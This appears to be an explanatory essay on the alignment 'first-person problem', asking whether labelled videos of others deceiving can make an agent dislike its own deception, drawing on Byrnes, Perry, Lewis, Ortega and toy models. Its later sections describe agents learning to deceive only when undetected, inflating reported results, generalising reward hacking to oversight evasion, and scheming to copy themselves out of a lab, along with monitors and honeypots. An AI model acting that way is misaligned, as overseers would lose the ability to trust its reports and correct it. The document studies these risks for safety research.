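# Learning an agent's own norm violations from third-person labelled examples

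## What the problem is and why it arises

The first-person problem is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend. The question is how an agent could learn from examples of other people's misconduct to avoid the same misconduct itself. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes named the problem in *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001* (2021). Byrnes's usual example is a video of Alice deceiving Bob. Such videos are easy to find, and a person can label one "deception" in a few seconds. But the designer mainly wants the system to reject any plan of its own that amounts to "I am deceiving Bob", and it is not obvious how labelling Alice's conduct could teach it to do so.

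A third-person label is a label on conduct that the agent watches or reads about but does not perform. A first-person label is a label on something the agent itself does or plans. Designers can get third-person labels in almost any quantity. First-person labels are more directly relevant to what the agent will do, but they are harder to get because someone has to let the agent act and then notice when it misbehaves.

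### The kind of agent in question

An agent here is a system that chooses actions. Byrnes writes mainly about agents that learn by reinforcement, in which a training process gives the agent a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. The agent learns a world model from experience, which is an internal picture of how things are and what follows from what. It also learns a value function, which estimates from past rewards how good a given thought or plan is. The agent acts on plans that score well and drops those that score badly. Saying that such an agent dislikes deceiving people means that plans to deceive them score badly.

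Byrnes thinks the human brain has a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem (*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, 2026). This function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and compassion and the desire for justice also come from it, directly or indirectly. The programmers of a brain-like artificial agent would have to write its reward function themselves, and they could not count on kindness emerging by itself. Byrnes points out that MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, would produce random outputs for ever with its reward fixed at zero, and would never begin to pursue justice.

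A programmer also can't write "deceiving people is bad" directly into the agent, because the agent builds its world model from scratch and nobody labels the parts. Byrnes imagines looking inside and finding that entry 98739 tends to come before entry 24567982, and that the value function gives entry 5892748 a value of +3.52 in the context of entry 83246. Some cluster of entries may function as the concept of deception. Labelled examples are a way to reach that cluster without knowing where it is. The programmer shows the agent many deceptions and labels each one, and the learning algorithm connects the label to the cluster.

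The thought of a thing and the thought of oneself doing it can have different scores. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), Byrnes gives the example of someone trying to quit smoking, who finds the idea of a cigarette appealing but not the idea of being someone who is smoking again. Similarly, training that gives a bad score to deception in general, or to Alice's deception, may not change how the agent scores the thought of its own deception.

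Language models are a partly separate case. According to Byrnes, they get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating text, and this kind of imitation turns what a system observes directly into what it does. Byrnes concludes that good behaviour in language models is weak evidence of how agents trained by reinforcement will behave. The distinction is less clear for models trained in both ways.

### How Byrnes came to it

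The 2021 post surveys ways of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people do. Byrnes wanted an agent that tries to help its supervisor, and started from people's reasons for helping. Some people help because they enjoy praise, and avoid deceit because they dread the anger if they are caught. An agent built that way would deceive its supervisor as soon as it found a plan with no chance of discovery. Other people help because they like to see others happy. An agent built that way would deceive its supervisor whenever doing so left the supervisor more content. Still other people dislike deception itself and don't like to think of themselves as deceivers. That motive applies even when a lie would succeed or would leave its victim better off.

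To give an agent that last motive, Byrnes considered using labelled examples from video or written descriptions. An alternative was to mark directly the concepts associated with words such as "helpful" and "manipulative". Besides being numerous, third-person labels can be collected without letting a possibly dangerous agent misbehave. A person labelling a film can also see the whole story, including the lie that Bob never discovers, so they can label the lie rather than the row that follows. Rewards for the agent's own behaviour, by contrast, depend on what its supervisors notice.

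Byrnes saw two obstacles to building an agent's motives from examples. The first was that those motives would conflict in odd cases, and Byrnes hoped the agent could then simply do nothing until a programmer had investigated. The second was that the examples show other people's behavior. The agent should come to find the self-reflective thought "I, the AGI, am manipulating Bob" unpleasant, not the sight of Alice manipulating Bob. Marking words has the same problem, since it may produce an agent that thinks highly of helpfulness in the abstract but has no particular inclination to help. Byrnes admitted to being stuck on the second obstacle and asked readers for ideas.

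Byrnes returned to the question later in 2021, when planning further research, and in 2022 tied it to a specific component, the thought assessor. This is a learned function that scores the agent's current thought on one quality, such as "this involves me deceiving someone". Byrnes suggested others for whether the agent is being helpful, whether anyone gets hurt, and whether the plan tampers with the agent's own learning process. The agent would combine these scores to evaluate a plan. Adding them up is probably a bad idea, because a very good score on one quality could then outweigh disastrous scores on all the others. Byrnes preferred a formula with strongly diminishing returns, perhaps with a minimum score that every plan must reach on each quality. To train the assessors, programmers would show the agent a lot of video, labelled to indicate when each assessor should respond. They would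 then freeze the assessors and deploy the agent.

The assessor should respond to "this involves *me* deceiving someone", but in every training example somebody else does the deceiving.

Byrnes has since considered a few possible solutions. One may lie in human social instincts, since small children often want to do what they see an older child do. Another depends on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Byrnes suggests that researchers might find a structure in the agent's mind that stands for "X helping Y" while it watches Alice help Bob. They could then replace X with the agent and Y with its supervisor, and make the result score well. In a January 2026 revision, Byrnes called this idea vague and had little hope that it would work.

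### Two rules an agent might learn

Even if the labels do have some effect, training against deception could leave the agent with either of two different preferences. It might acquire an own-conduct rule, which is a preference about what it does itself ("I must not deceive"), or an impersonal rule, which is a preference about what happens, whoever does it ("there should be less deception"). An agent with either rule would avoid lying in most everyday situations, so a supervisor could watch it for a long time without learning which one it has.

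Philosophers call reasons of the own-conduct sort agent-relative and reasons of the impersonal sort agent-neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces the distinction to Thomas Nagel, who drew it in 1970 in other words. Derek Parfit supplied the present terms in 1984, and Nagel then took them over. Nagel's test is to write the reason out as a general principle and see whether the principle has to refer back to the person whose reason it is. For deception, the two principles would run:

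- Impersonal: for any agent *p* and any action *A*, if *A* will reduce the amount of deception, then *p* has reason to do *A*.
- Own-conduct: for any agent *p* and any action *A*, if *A* will keep *p* from deceiving anyone, then *p* has reason to do *A*.

Unlike the impersonal principle, the own-conduct principle mentions *p* inside its condition. Parfit drew the same distinction in terms of aims. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims. For example, it gives me the aim that I don't deceive and you the aim that you don't.

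The distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons does not perfectly match the designer's worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the principle that an action's being a violent assault is a reason not to perform it. This principle counts as agent-neutral because its wording does not refer back to the agent, yet it gives nobody a reason to reduce the number of assaults. For someone building an AI system, a rule's wording matters less than whether it makes the agent responsible for managing everyone's conduct.

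The rules give different answers when, for example, an agent can stop five people from lying by telling one lie itself. An agent following the impersonal rule lies, because one lie is fewer than five, while an agent following the own-conduct rule doesn't, because it counts only its own lies. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, calls an own-conduct prohibition an agent-centred restriction. Roughly, this is a restriction that one must sometimes not break even where breaking it would minimise the total number of violations of it and have no other morally relevant consequences. Lecture notes on Nagel from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) make the same point about maltreatment, that a reason not to maltreat people is not just a reason to bring it about that nobody is maltreated.

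### Which rule a designer should want

Byrnes says it is good news if an agent dislikes being deceptive itself, but if it dislikes *people* being deceptive, its owners should shut it off before it escapes their control and kills everyone.

Byrnes doesn't spell out the intermediate steps, but they are easy to fill in. There will be some deception as long as there are people, so an agent that wants to reduce it has reason to monitor people, restrict them and, in the extreme, eliminate them. The goal also allows the agent to deceive its supervisors, as long as total deception falls, and gives it a reason to seek power. Agents with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from shutdown, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Byrnes traces this to preferences about the future state of the world, especially the distant future, when early efforts have had time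 to produce results. An own-conduct rule doesn't give the agent such a long-term goal, because the agent can fully satisfy the rule today by not deceiving anyone.

The catastrophic version requires an agent that is very capable and has little else to restrain it. A weaker agent with the impersonal rule would more likely be a nuisance that exposes people's white lies. Byrnes would not want that outcome either. The agent should hold itself to a strict standard but not intervene when it sees one bystander deceive another.

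Some readers will object to an agent caring specifically about its own norm violations. Deception is bad whoever does it, they will say, and an agent that avoids lying while five other people lie seems to care more about its record than about the victims. Byrnes has some sympathy with this objection. In his view, thinking too much about their own part in things leads people to compete for credit, avoid blame, and treat harm by omission as nobody's fault.

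Scheffler puts the complaint in terms of rationality. If we accept that a goal is desirable, we ordinarily think it rational, other things equal, to choose the option that achieves it better. So if violations are objectionable, how can it be wrong to do what leads to the fewest? The philosopher Philippa Foot had tried to dissolve this puzzle by arguing that talk of better and worse states of affairs belongs to the virtue of benevolence and loses any clear sense once justice forbids the act in question. Scheffler was not persuaded, partly because the puzzle arises even without such talk. It requires only that fewer violations will occur if I act one way than another, and that it would be preferable for none to occur. Scheffler thought a satisfying defence of the restrictions would have to either reconcile them with goal-directed rationality or show that they express another form of rationality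 that we also recognise.

Byrnes attempts neither, which seems fine here because the reply is advice about what to build first. Until AGIs have many generations of proven reliability behind them, Byrnes would have them treat a bad outcome they caused as much worse than one they had nothing to do with. Such an agent would presumably be cautious and, when in doubt, do nothing. Even someone who believes that only the total number of lies matters could accept this, because the two rules demand very different judgements from an agent. Under the own-conduct rule, it has to recognise that what it is about to say is a lie, whereas to follow the impersonal rule well, it has to predict correctly that its lie will prevent five others. If that prediction is wrong, there is one more lie in the world.

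A remaining question is what counts as the agent's own action, since an agent could follow the rule literally and still get others to deceive people for it. Byrnes thinks the human notion is fairly robust here. If someone builds a robot that robs a bank, nobody accepts the excuse that the robot did it. An artificial agent might learn a narrower notion, and its designers would have to find out whether it had.

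Rules about its own conduct also cannot be an agent's only motivation. Byrnes expects an agent with no preferences about the future to accomplish nothing of note, and to lose out to a less careful competitor's agent that has them. The rules therefore have to operate alongside ordinary goals and constrain them, which makes the agent less useful. Byrnes conceded in 2021 that an agent designed to hold back when its motives conflict would have an adjustable level of caution, with more caution making it safer but less capable, and that this is not a great thing to give companies in a race. An agent that sometimes freezes could still do valuable work, including designing safer successors. If it froze at every plan, its owners would reduce its caution until it started getting things done, and it is unclear how much protection would remain.

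## Why labels on others do not settle how an agent judges itself

Training a thought assessor on video repeats the same loop many thousands of times. The agent watches a moment of a clip in which Alice tells Bob that a shop is shut when it is open. Its world model interprets the moment and activates learned features, perhaps for a shop, a woman talking, a false statement and a man who believes it. The assessor combines the active features into a score. The programmer has labelled that moment −1 for deception, and the gap between the label and the score is the error signal. The learning algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights on the active features, and only those, to reduce the error. After enough clips, the assessor gives about −1 to deceptive moments and 0 to the rest, including moments in clips it was never trained on.

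Later, while working, the agent considers telling its supervisor that a test passed when it failed. This thought activates features in the same world model. The assessor combines those features using the weights it learned from video, and the resulting score helps decide whether the agent goes ahead. The score therefore depends on which features the plan shares with the clips, and on how much of the learned weight those features carry.

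Byrnes had some hope in 2021 that an agent's general concept of deception could be found by comparing what different examples activate in its world model. Showing the agent the word "deception" might activate a few thousand entries, and the video of Alice and Bob might activate tens of thousands. The entries active both times could be the concept. Byrnes had no strong argument for or against this and did not know how anyone would check it. The word and the video have little in common besides their subject, so the overlap would at least leave out Alice's face and the shop. But it might not include whatever is active when the agent plans a deception of its own.

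### A toy example

A small example, with numbers invented for illustration, makes the difficulty exact. The assessor is linear: its score is the sum of the weights on the active features. Each feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. All weights start at zero, and training is by gradient descent on the squared error, so each clip moves the weight of every active feature a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Every clip shows someone other than the agent. Deception has the label −1 and everything else has the label 0. Three features matter:

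- *D* is active for any deception, whoever does it.
- *O* is active for deception by another.
- *M* is active for deception by me, the agent.

If the world model has only *D*, the weight on *D* falls to −1. The agent's own deception also activates *D*, so it scores −1 too, and the labels transfer completely.

If the world model has both *D* and *O*, every deceptive clip activates both. Training adjusts their weights equally until they add up to −1, so each ends at −0.5. The agent's own deception activates *D* but not *O*, so it scores −0.5.

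If the world model has only *O* and *M*, the weight on *O* goes to −1. No clip activates *M*, so its weight stays at 0, and the agent's own deception scores 0.

| Features in the world model | Learned weights | Another's deception | Own deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | *D* = −1 | −1 | −1 |
| *D* and *O* | *D* = −0.5, *O* = −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| *O* and *M* | *O* = −1, *M* = 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The rule Byrnes wants | – | 0 | −1 |

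A programmer who tested these three assessors on new videos of other people could not tell them apart.

With all three features present, the problem is worse. The clips fix only the sum of the weights on *D* and *O*, which must be −1. The score for the agent's own deception is the weight on *D* plus the weight on *M*, which can take any value. Weights of −1, 0 and 0 on *D*, *O* and *M* give a score of −1, weights of 0, −1 and 0 give 0, and weights of −1, 0 and +2 give +1. An agent with the last set of weights favours deceiving people, yet it matches every label. More clips of other people would not narrow this down, because they don't activate *M*. Clips of the agent behaving harmlessly are safe to collect, but they don't activate *M* either.

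Starting from zero in a linear model, gradient descent does reach a single solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is −0.5, −0.5 and 0. But that solution depends on the algorithm and the features, not on what the programmer meant by the labels. If *O* responded three times as strongly as *D*, *O* would get most of the weight, and the agent's own deception would score only −0.1.

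A capable agent probably wouldn't have only *O* and *M*, because it would be wasteful to learn separately that its own lies mislead people just as Alice's do. Some sharing therefore seems likely, which makes the first two rows of the table more realistic. But *O* doesn't have to be a concept of other people. Any feature that is active whenever the clips show deception and inactive when the agent is planning will take some of the weight, such as a feature that detects the strained expression actors put on when their characters lie.

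Even perfect sharing does not produce the own-conduct rule in the bottom row. An assessor with that row's scores would be wrong by a full point on every deceptive clip, so training would push it away from them. Generalisation can at best produce the impersonal rule in the top row, which Byrnes considers dangerous. To get the own-conduct rule, somebody also has to transform the labels by putting the agent in Alice's place and removing the penalty on Alice.

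Using the assessor only on the agent's plans, and never on what it observes, would not avoid this problem, because plans include predictions about other people. If the agent considers leaving Alice alone with Bob, it may foresee Alice deceiving Bob, and the plan would then score −1, while locking Alice out would score 0. To ignore Alice's part, the agent would need a way to identify which parts of a plan are its own actions, and the labels do not provide one.

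### Does likeness to Alice settle it?

One commenter on Byrnes's 2021 research plan couldn't see why there was a problem. The commenter thought that an agent with a good enough model of other people's deception would learn that it is quite similar to Alice and conclude that its own deception is bad too. Where does this reasoning fail?

Byrnes replied that an agent can, without logical inconsistency, think it bad for Alice to deceive Bob and good for the agent itself to deceive Bob. The commenter then proposed a weaker reading, that an agent might put itself in the wrongdoer's place by default but nobody has given an argument that it will. Byrnes went further, saying that an agent could put itself in Alice's place, Bob's place, or neither, and expected neither unless its designers had given it something like human social instincts.

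The commenter recalled experiments in which crows, and perhaps other animals, seemed to take another's perspective. Byrnes answered that understanding a situation from someone else's point of view is different from changing one's own goals as a result. Nearly any agent has a use for predicting what others will do, but hardly any has a use for changing what it wants. Byrnes gave the example of a person who thinks it good for spiders to eat flies. This person can imagine being a spider chasing a fly without wanting to eat one. The commenter agreed and added that most AIs would not come to want ice cream from watching someone enjoy it.

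Alice's case differs from the spider's because few people think of a spider's diet as a moral matter, while "deception is wrong" looks like a judgement that ought to apply to everyone. R. M. Hare gave the best-known version of this idea in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He argued that moral judgements are universalizable, which means that anyone who makes one about one case is committed to the same judgement about every case with the same general features. The fact that *I* am the one acting is not a general feature. In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he must accept that C ought to imprison B. On this view, an agent that judged Alice's lie wrong and its own similar lie permissible would be misusing the word "wrong".

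Universalizability is the strongest argument for the commenter's view, and it would supply the missing step from judging others to judging oneself. "Alice ought not to deceive" becomes "nobody ought to deceive", which implies "I ought not to deceive". It doesn't by itself imply "I ought to stop Alice". Hare also argued that universalizability leads to utilitarianism, an impersonal theory, but that conclusion needs further premises.

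But Hare's thesis constrains only those who make moral judgements. A thought assessor's −1 for Alice's deception is more like a distaste, which doesn't commit the agent to judging its own deception the same way. Someone who hates to see others smoke may smoke without contradicting themselves. Hare allowed that a person can escape the argument by declining to make moral judgements. Learning that it resembles Alice doesn't help the agent either, because the resemblance is just another fact. Byrnes endorses Hume's law, the thesis that no "ought" follows from premises that are all "is", in the *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, and notes that a system which only learns to predict acquires only the "is". Not all philosophers accept Hume's law, but the commenter's argument still needs the agent to care about being consistent in its standards, and someone would have to build in that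 additional motive.

Byrnes granted part of this in the exchange, saying that an AI that wanted to follow human norms would treat "Alice shouldn't deceive Bob" as at least weak evidence for "I shouldn't deceive Bob". But how to make an AI want to follow human norms is still an open question. Byrnes thought that solving the first-person problem would help with that, so using this evidence to solve the first-person problem looks circular.

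### "I" is not just another name

According to an old argument in philosophy, the feature for "me" in the toy example is not just another name on a list with Alice and Bob. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round and round a supermarket counter, trying to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell them about the mess. When he eventually realised that the sack was in his own cart, he stopped and tidied it.

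A change of belief explains why Perry stopped, but the new belief is hard to state without the word "I". "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if Perry also believes "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. Perry points out that "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain his behaviour equally well if he believed he was de Gaulle. Any description has the same problem. Perry might believe that the only bearded philosopher in the shop is making a mess, but that would explain his stopping only if he also believed he was that philosopher. He could also be wrong about the beard, having forgotten that he had shaved, and still be right that he was making a mess.

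Perry then adds mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a man with a leaking sack, doesn't recognise himself, and correctly says "he is making a mess". He has a true belief about the right person, formed by looking at him, but it makes him push his cart faster to catch up.

One reader suggested to Byrnes that the AI be shown labelled videos of itself being honest and dishonest. The agent would learn that a certain AI, called Joe, was honest in one clip and dishonest in another. This is closer to first-person data than a clip of Alice, but the agent could watch Joe as Perry watched the man in the mirror, without recognising itself. It also has to believe that it is Joe, and the score it has learned for Joe's conduct has to carry over to the thoughts it has when it is about to act. The reader did propose telling the agent that it is Joe. That would establish the belief, but the score might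 still not carry over.

Perry's solution separates what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who think "I am making a mess" each believe something different, because each belief is about a different person. But they are all in the same kind of state, and we can predict from that state that each will look in their own cart. A designer therefore has to attach a low score to the state in which the agent thinks "I am deceiving Bob". It is not enough to attach the score to the fact that a particular individual is deceiving Bob, even if that individual is the agent.

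David Lewis reaches a similar conclusion in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) by changing what the objects of belief are. Philosophers usually take them to be propositions, which for Lewis are sets of possible worlds. Lewis imagines two gods who know every proposition true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Since they know every true proposition, what they lack can't be a proposition. Lewis therefore proposes that the objects of belief are properties, which believers ascribe to themselves. Such beliefs are called *de se*, "about oneself".

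As Holton (2005) explains in a course handout, ordinary factual belief is then a special case, in which one ascribes to oneself the property of living in a certain kind of world. A labelled clip leads the agent to ascribe to itself the property of living in a world where Alice deceives Bob, but the programmer wants a bad score for the property of deceiving Bob. An agent could have either property without the other.

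An agent could learn a great deal about itself from records without realizing that they describe it. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, retells Hector-Neri Castañeda's example of a soldier who does something heroic in battle and then loses his memory to an injury. The soldier could later read everything on record about the hero and admire him without taking any credit.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in a 2013 book that the special role of "I" is an illusion, and that cases like the messy shopper only show that people can think of one thing in two ways without realising it is the same thing. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that essential indexicals exist in the sense he intended. The designer faces the same difficulty whoever is right, because even on Cappelen and Dever's view the agent may have two representations of itself, and a score that training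 attached to one may be missing from the other.

### Knowing one's own intentions

Watching a deception provides different evidence from planning one, even apart from differences in camera position, which are mostly a problem for people who train robots from video. P. F. Strawson discussed the general point in *Individuals* (1959). We say that other people are in pain or going for a walk because of what we observe them doing, but we say the same of ourselves without relying on observation. For example, someone coiling a rope does not need to watch their hands to know what they are doing.

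A viewer concludes that Alice is deceiving Bob from the mismatch between her words and an earlier scene, her expression when Bob turns away, and Bob's anger at the end. When an agent is about to deceive its supervisor, none of this has happened yet. The agent's plan may be the only evidence there will ever be, so an assessor that relied on facial expressions and quarrels for its accuracy would have little to use.

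Strawson held that a predicate such as "is in pain" has the same meaning whether people apply it to themselves or to others, and that a person who could apply it in only one of these ways would not have understood it. This supports the commenter's view, because someone who has mastered the concept of deception in Strawson's sense has something like the shared feature *D*. But Strawson's account describes what mastery is, not whether training on labelled video produces it or only produces a good detector of other people's lies.

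### Watching an action and choosing one

An observed action also carries information that a chosen one does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that box.

Somebody who sees the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is there, since by Bayes' rule the probability is (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1. A model trained on the expert's games then plays by itself, without being told where the prize is. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. If it applies the same calculation to its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and it would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that box. The correct probability is still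 ½, because choosing a box at random gives no information about what is inside.

Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own actions as interventions in the causal sense. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts its link to its usual causes, so it provides evidence about what comes after it but none about what came before. They compare this to how the brain's motor system sends a copy of each command to the sensory system, which can then discount the effects of the body's own movements. One hypothesis is that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

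Ortega (2024), in *How to translate third-person into first-person?*, puts the difference in two formulas. Let *x* be an action, *y* its outcome, and θ whatever the demonstrator knows or intends that the learner cannot see. Then:

- Watching: P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(θ) P(*y* | *x*, θ) R(*x*, θ)
- Acting: P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(θ) P(*y* | *x*, θ)

Both sums run over the possible values of θ. The extra term R(*x*, θ) is P(*x*, θ) divided by P(*x*) P(θ). It measures how closely the demonstrator's choice tracks the hidden factor. In the game, R is 2 when the expert's box matches the prize and 0 when it doesn't, so it turns a probability of ½ into certainty. For the learner's own uninformed choice, R is always 1.

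The same thing could happen to an assessor that judges whether anyone gets hurt. Suppose the clips show drivers at a blind junction. A mirror outside the camera's view lets them see whether the road is clear, which it is half the time, and they drive on only when it is. No clip of a driver driving on is labelled "harm", so the assessor gives that action a score of 0. An agent that can't see the mirror and drives on will hit someone half the time, so the score should be −0.5. The agent might also take its own decision to drive on as a sign that the road is clear, because the road was clear for every driver it has seen drive on.

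This obstacle is easier to remove than the others. Ortega shows that the two formulas agree when something the learner can see fully determines the hidden factor, and watching is then as good as acting. Showing the mirror in the clips would be enough. When the hidden factor is the demonstrator's intention, the learner has to invent an explanation for the demonstrator's choices and use that in place of the intention. Ortega concludes that translating to the first person requires the learner to add causal information that the data doesn't contain.

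The two formulas concern what will happen, so getting them right does not determine how an agent scores its own deception. The agent may also have learned how to deceive, since every clip labelled "deception" demonstrates how to do it. Ortega warns that a learner that copies behaviour from demonstrations can also adopt purposes that operate independently of its built-in reward.

### When the world model changes after training

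The world model keeps learning after the programmers freeze the assessors' weights. Byrnes expects any brain-like AGI to keep learning in this way, and the *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* objects to relying on interpretability partly because people would have to keep pausing such a system to re-examine it.

A frozen assessor is a set of weights on features, and it keeps its meaning only as long as the features keep theirs. In the best case from the toy example, one shared feature, *D*, has a weight of −1. Suppose that after some months of work, the agent develops a finer understanding of deception, with the old *D* for saying false things and a new feature for choosing true statements that leave somebody with a false belief. The new feature has no weight, and the frozen assessor can't give it one. A plan to mislead the supervisor with carefully selected facts therefore scores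 0, although the agent understands what the plan would do. Drift could also make the assessor too strict. If *D* gradually came to respond to any statement that the listener won't welcome, the agent would avoid giving honest bad news.

Byrnes thinks a frozen assessor could become attached to something quite arbitrary, and suggests that the agent could occasionally return to the labelled videos. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect when the agent's concepts are breaking down, but is much less sure what the agent should do then.

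Retraining on the videos would help with Alice. If the new feature is active when she misleads Bob with true statements, fresh labels will give it a negative weight. But retraining has the same limits as the original training, because concepts that the agent forms about its own work, such as which test results its supervisor tends not to check, may never be active while it watches videos of other people. Their weights would then stay at zero however often the assessor was retrained, and it would still pass every video test. To find the gap, a programmer would have to see how the assessor responds when the agent itself is considering a deception.

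## Labelling the agent's own actions through reinforcement

A designer can get labels on the agent's own deceptions by letting the agent act. Supervisors give it tasks, look for violations in what it does, and penalise the ones they find. If the agent reports that a failed test passed and a supervisor catches the lie, the learning algorithm lowers the weights on the features that were active while the agent planned the lie. These include *M*, the feature for deception by the agent itself, which no clip of Alice could activate, so nobody has to translate third-person labels into first-person ones.

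Finding the violations is most of the work. A supervisor can compare the agent's reports with the logs, or set up a honeypot, a staged chance to cheat while apparently unobserved. Developers can ask a language model to report its own violations, or use a second model to monitor it. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o monitored a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. GPT-4o read the stronger model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

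In 2022 Byrnes described labelling the agent's own actions as the scary method, to be used only if the first-person problem turns out to have no solution. One reason is that the agent has to misbehave before anyone can penalise it. A lie about a test result does little harm, and a developer can collect thousands of such lies in a closed environment. But if the agent copies itself out of the laboratory or edits its own reward function, the penalty comes too late, after the plan has succeeded, as *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) points out. Developers will therefore have many labels on minor offences and none on the worst ones.

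The other reason is that the labels do not distinguish "the agent said something dishonest" from "the agent got caught saying something dishonest".

### Dishonest or caught

Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 of the agent's actions, of which 60 are deceptive. The overseer catches 45 of the deceptions and marks them bad. The other 15 look fine, so the overseer marks them good. Two rules that the agent might learn from these labels would do as follows:

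| Actions | Number | Overseer's label | "Deception is bad" | "Detectable deception is bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 940 | good | good | good |
| Deceptive, caught | 45 | bad | bad | bad |
| Deceptive, missed | 15 | good | bad | good |
| Errors | | | 15 | 0 |

The overseer meant to teach "deception is bad", which agrees with 98.5% of the labels. The 15 mistaken labels follow a pattern that the agent could learn, since each is for a deception of a kind that this overseer misses. The same number of random mistakes would do little harm, because they would have no such pattern.

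Even if the overseer catches all 60, both rules fit every label, so nobody can tell from the data which one the agent has learned.

The linear assessor from the toy example shows how an agent could move from one rule to the other. Each caught lie has the label −1 and everything else has 0. At first the agent has only *M* and cannot tell which lies will be caught. The weight on *M* settles at −45/60, or −0.75, so every lie gets a fairly strong negative score. Later the agent learns what its supervisor checks, and acquires a feature *C* that is active for the 45 detectable lies and not for the other 15. The best fit is now 0 on *M* and −1 on *C*, so an undetectable lie scores 0. Understanding its supervisor better has made the agent less honest. If all 60 lies had been caught, *M* and *C* would always have been active together. Both weights, starting from zero, would have ended at −0.5, and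 an undetectable lie would then score −0.5.

A successful lie may even earn a reward, because the supervisor believes the test passed. Scott Emmons defines the resulting behaviour, deceptive inflation, in AXRP's *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview. The definition compares the agent with a reference policy, which is some other way of behaving. The agent must make people overestimate its results by more than they would under the reference policy, and must also look better to them. Suppose each of the 60 lies covers up a failed task, and the reference policy is to admit every failure. An agent following that policy would get credit for 940 successes. The lying agent also achieves 940 but gets credit for 955, so it meets both conditions.

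A real overseer would not know that there were 60 deceptions to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack the examples needed to test a detector, because they can seldom be confident whether a model was being deceptive or honest in a given case.

### From uncaught lies to scheming

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) turns this confusion into a general argument about what kind of agent reinforcement produces. Byrnes calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. The score in a video game is behaviorist, and so is the usual reward for language models, where a second model, trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, scores the output.

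Under reinforcement, an agent can learn to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it and being penalised. No overseer catches every violation, especially in borderline cases, so training rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules". Since reinforcement learning tends to find whatever scores well, the agent ends up motivated to follow the rule with the exception. The first violations are trivial, such as leaving out something barely worth mentioning, but they gradually turn into covering things up.

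Byrnes then expects a capable agent to generalise from small evasions to large ones. Byrnes's usual example is an AI in a laboratory that would like to put a copy of itself on the internet, where the copy could gather money and power by any means. Because of instrumental convergence, the copy would be useful for almost any goal. Even if the goal were to write a great scientific paper, the copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters. Byrnes calls an agent a schemer if it acts docile while looking for a chance to do this, even if it never finds one and always behaves well. The argument is about what the agent would like to do. A developer could not learn this just by asking, since the agent would deny scheming whether or not it was a schemer.

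Byrnes thinks that an agent repeatedly penalised for violations in honeypots would become a better judge of temptations but would still want to commit them. Someone who buys a bad scone still likes good scones but looks more carefully at the next one. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes would still leave if a riot killed the guards and the gate stood open. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check on an agent but not as the main way to shape its motives.

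Some experimental evidence supports the step from small violations to large ones. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes training language models on reward hacks that did only minor harm. The rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. However, the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes generalisation easier. The models also learned from chosen examples, whereas Byrnes's argument concerns rewards for violations the agent has found itself.

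### Replies to the argument

An agent can learn "don't deceive unless nobody will find out" even though "don't deceive" is simpler and learning algorithms often favour simple rules. Byrnes argues that simplicity decides between rules only when there is no evidence, and here the agent has learned from experience that uncaught violations are rewarded. If MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue, a far more capable agent can learn an exception for unobserved lies.

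Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent cannot *systematically* exploit them, not perfect. He also thought Byrnes was assuming that hostile AIs would have perfect abilities but that the AIs helping the overseer would have flaws.

The worked example partly supports Shah. If the overseer catches 59 of the 60 lies, "detectable deception is bad" still fits better, with no errors against one for the competing rule. But the linear assessor learns this distinction in a slow final stage, as weight moves from *M* to *C*, and that stage takes about fourteen times as long as when 45 lies are caught. Training might well stop before the stage is complete. Byrnes has considered stopping training early on purpose, because too much training fits an agent's desires to the errors in its reward, but he thinks halting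 all updates after a set time is too crude.

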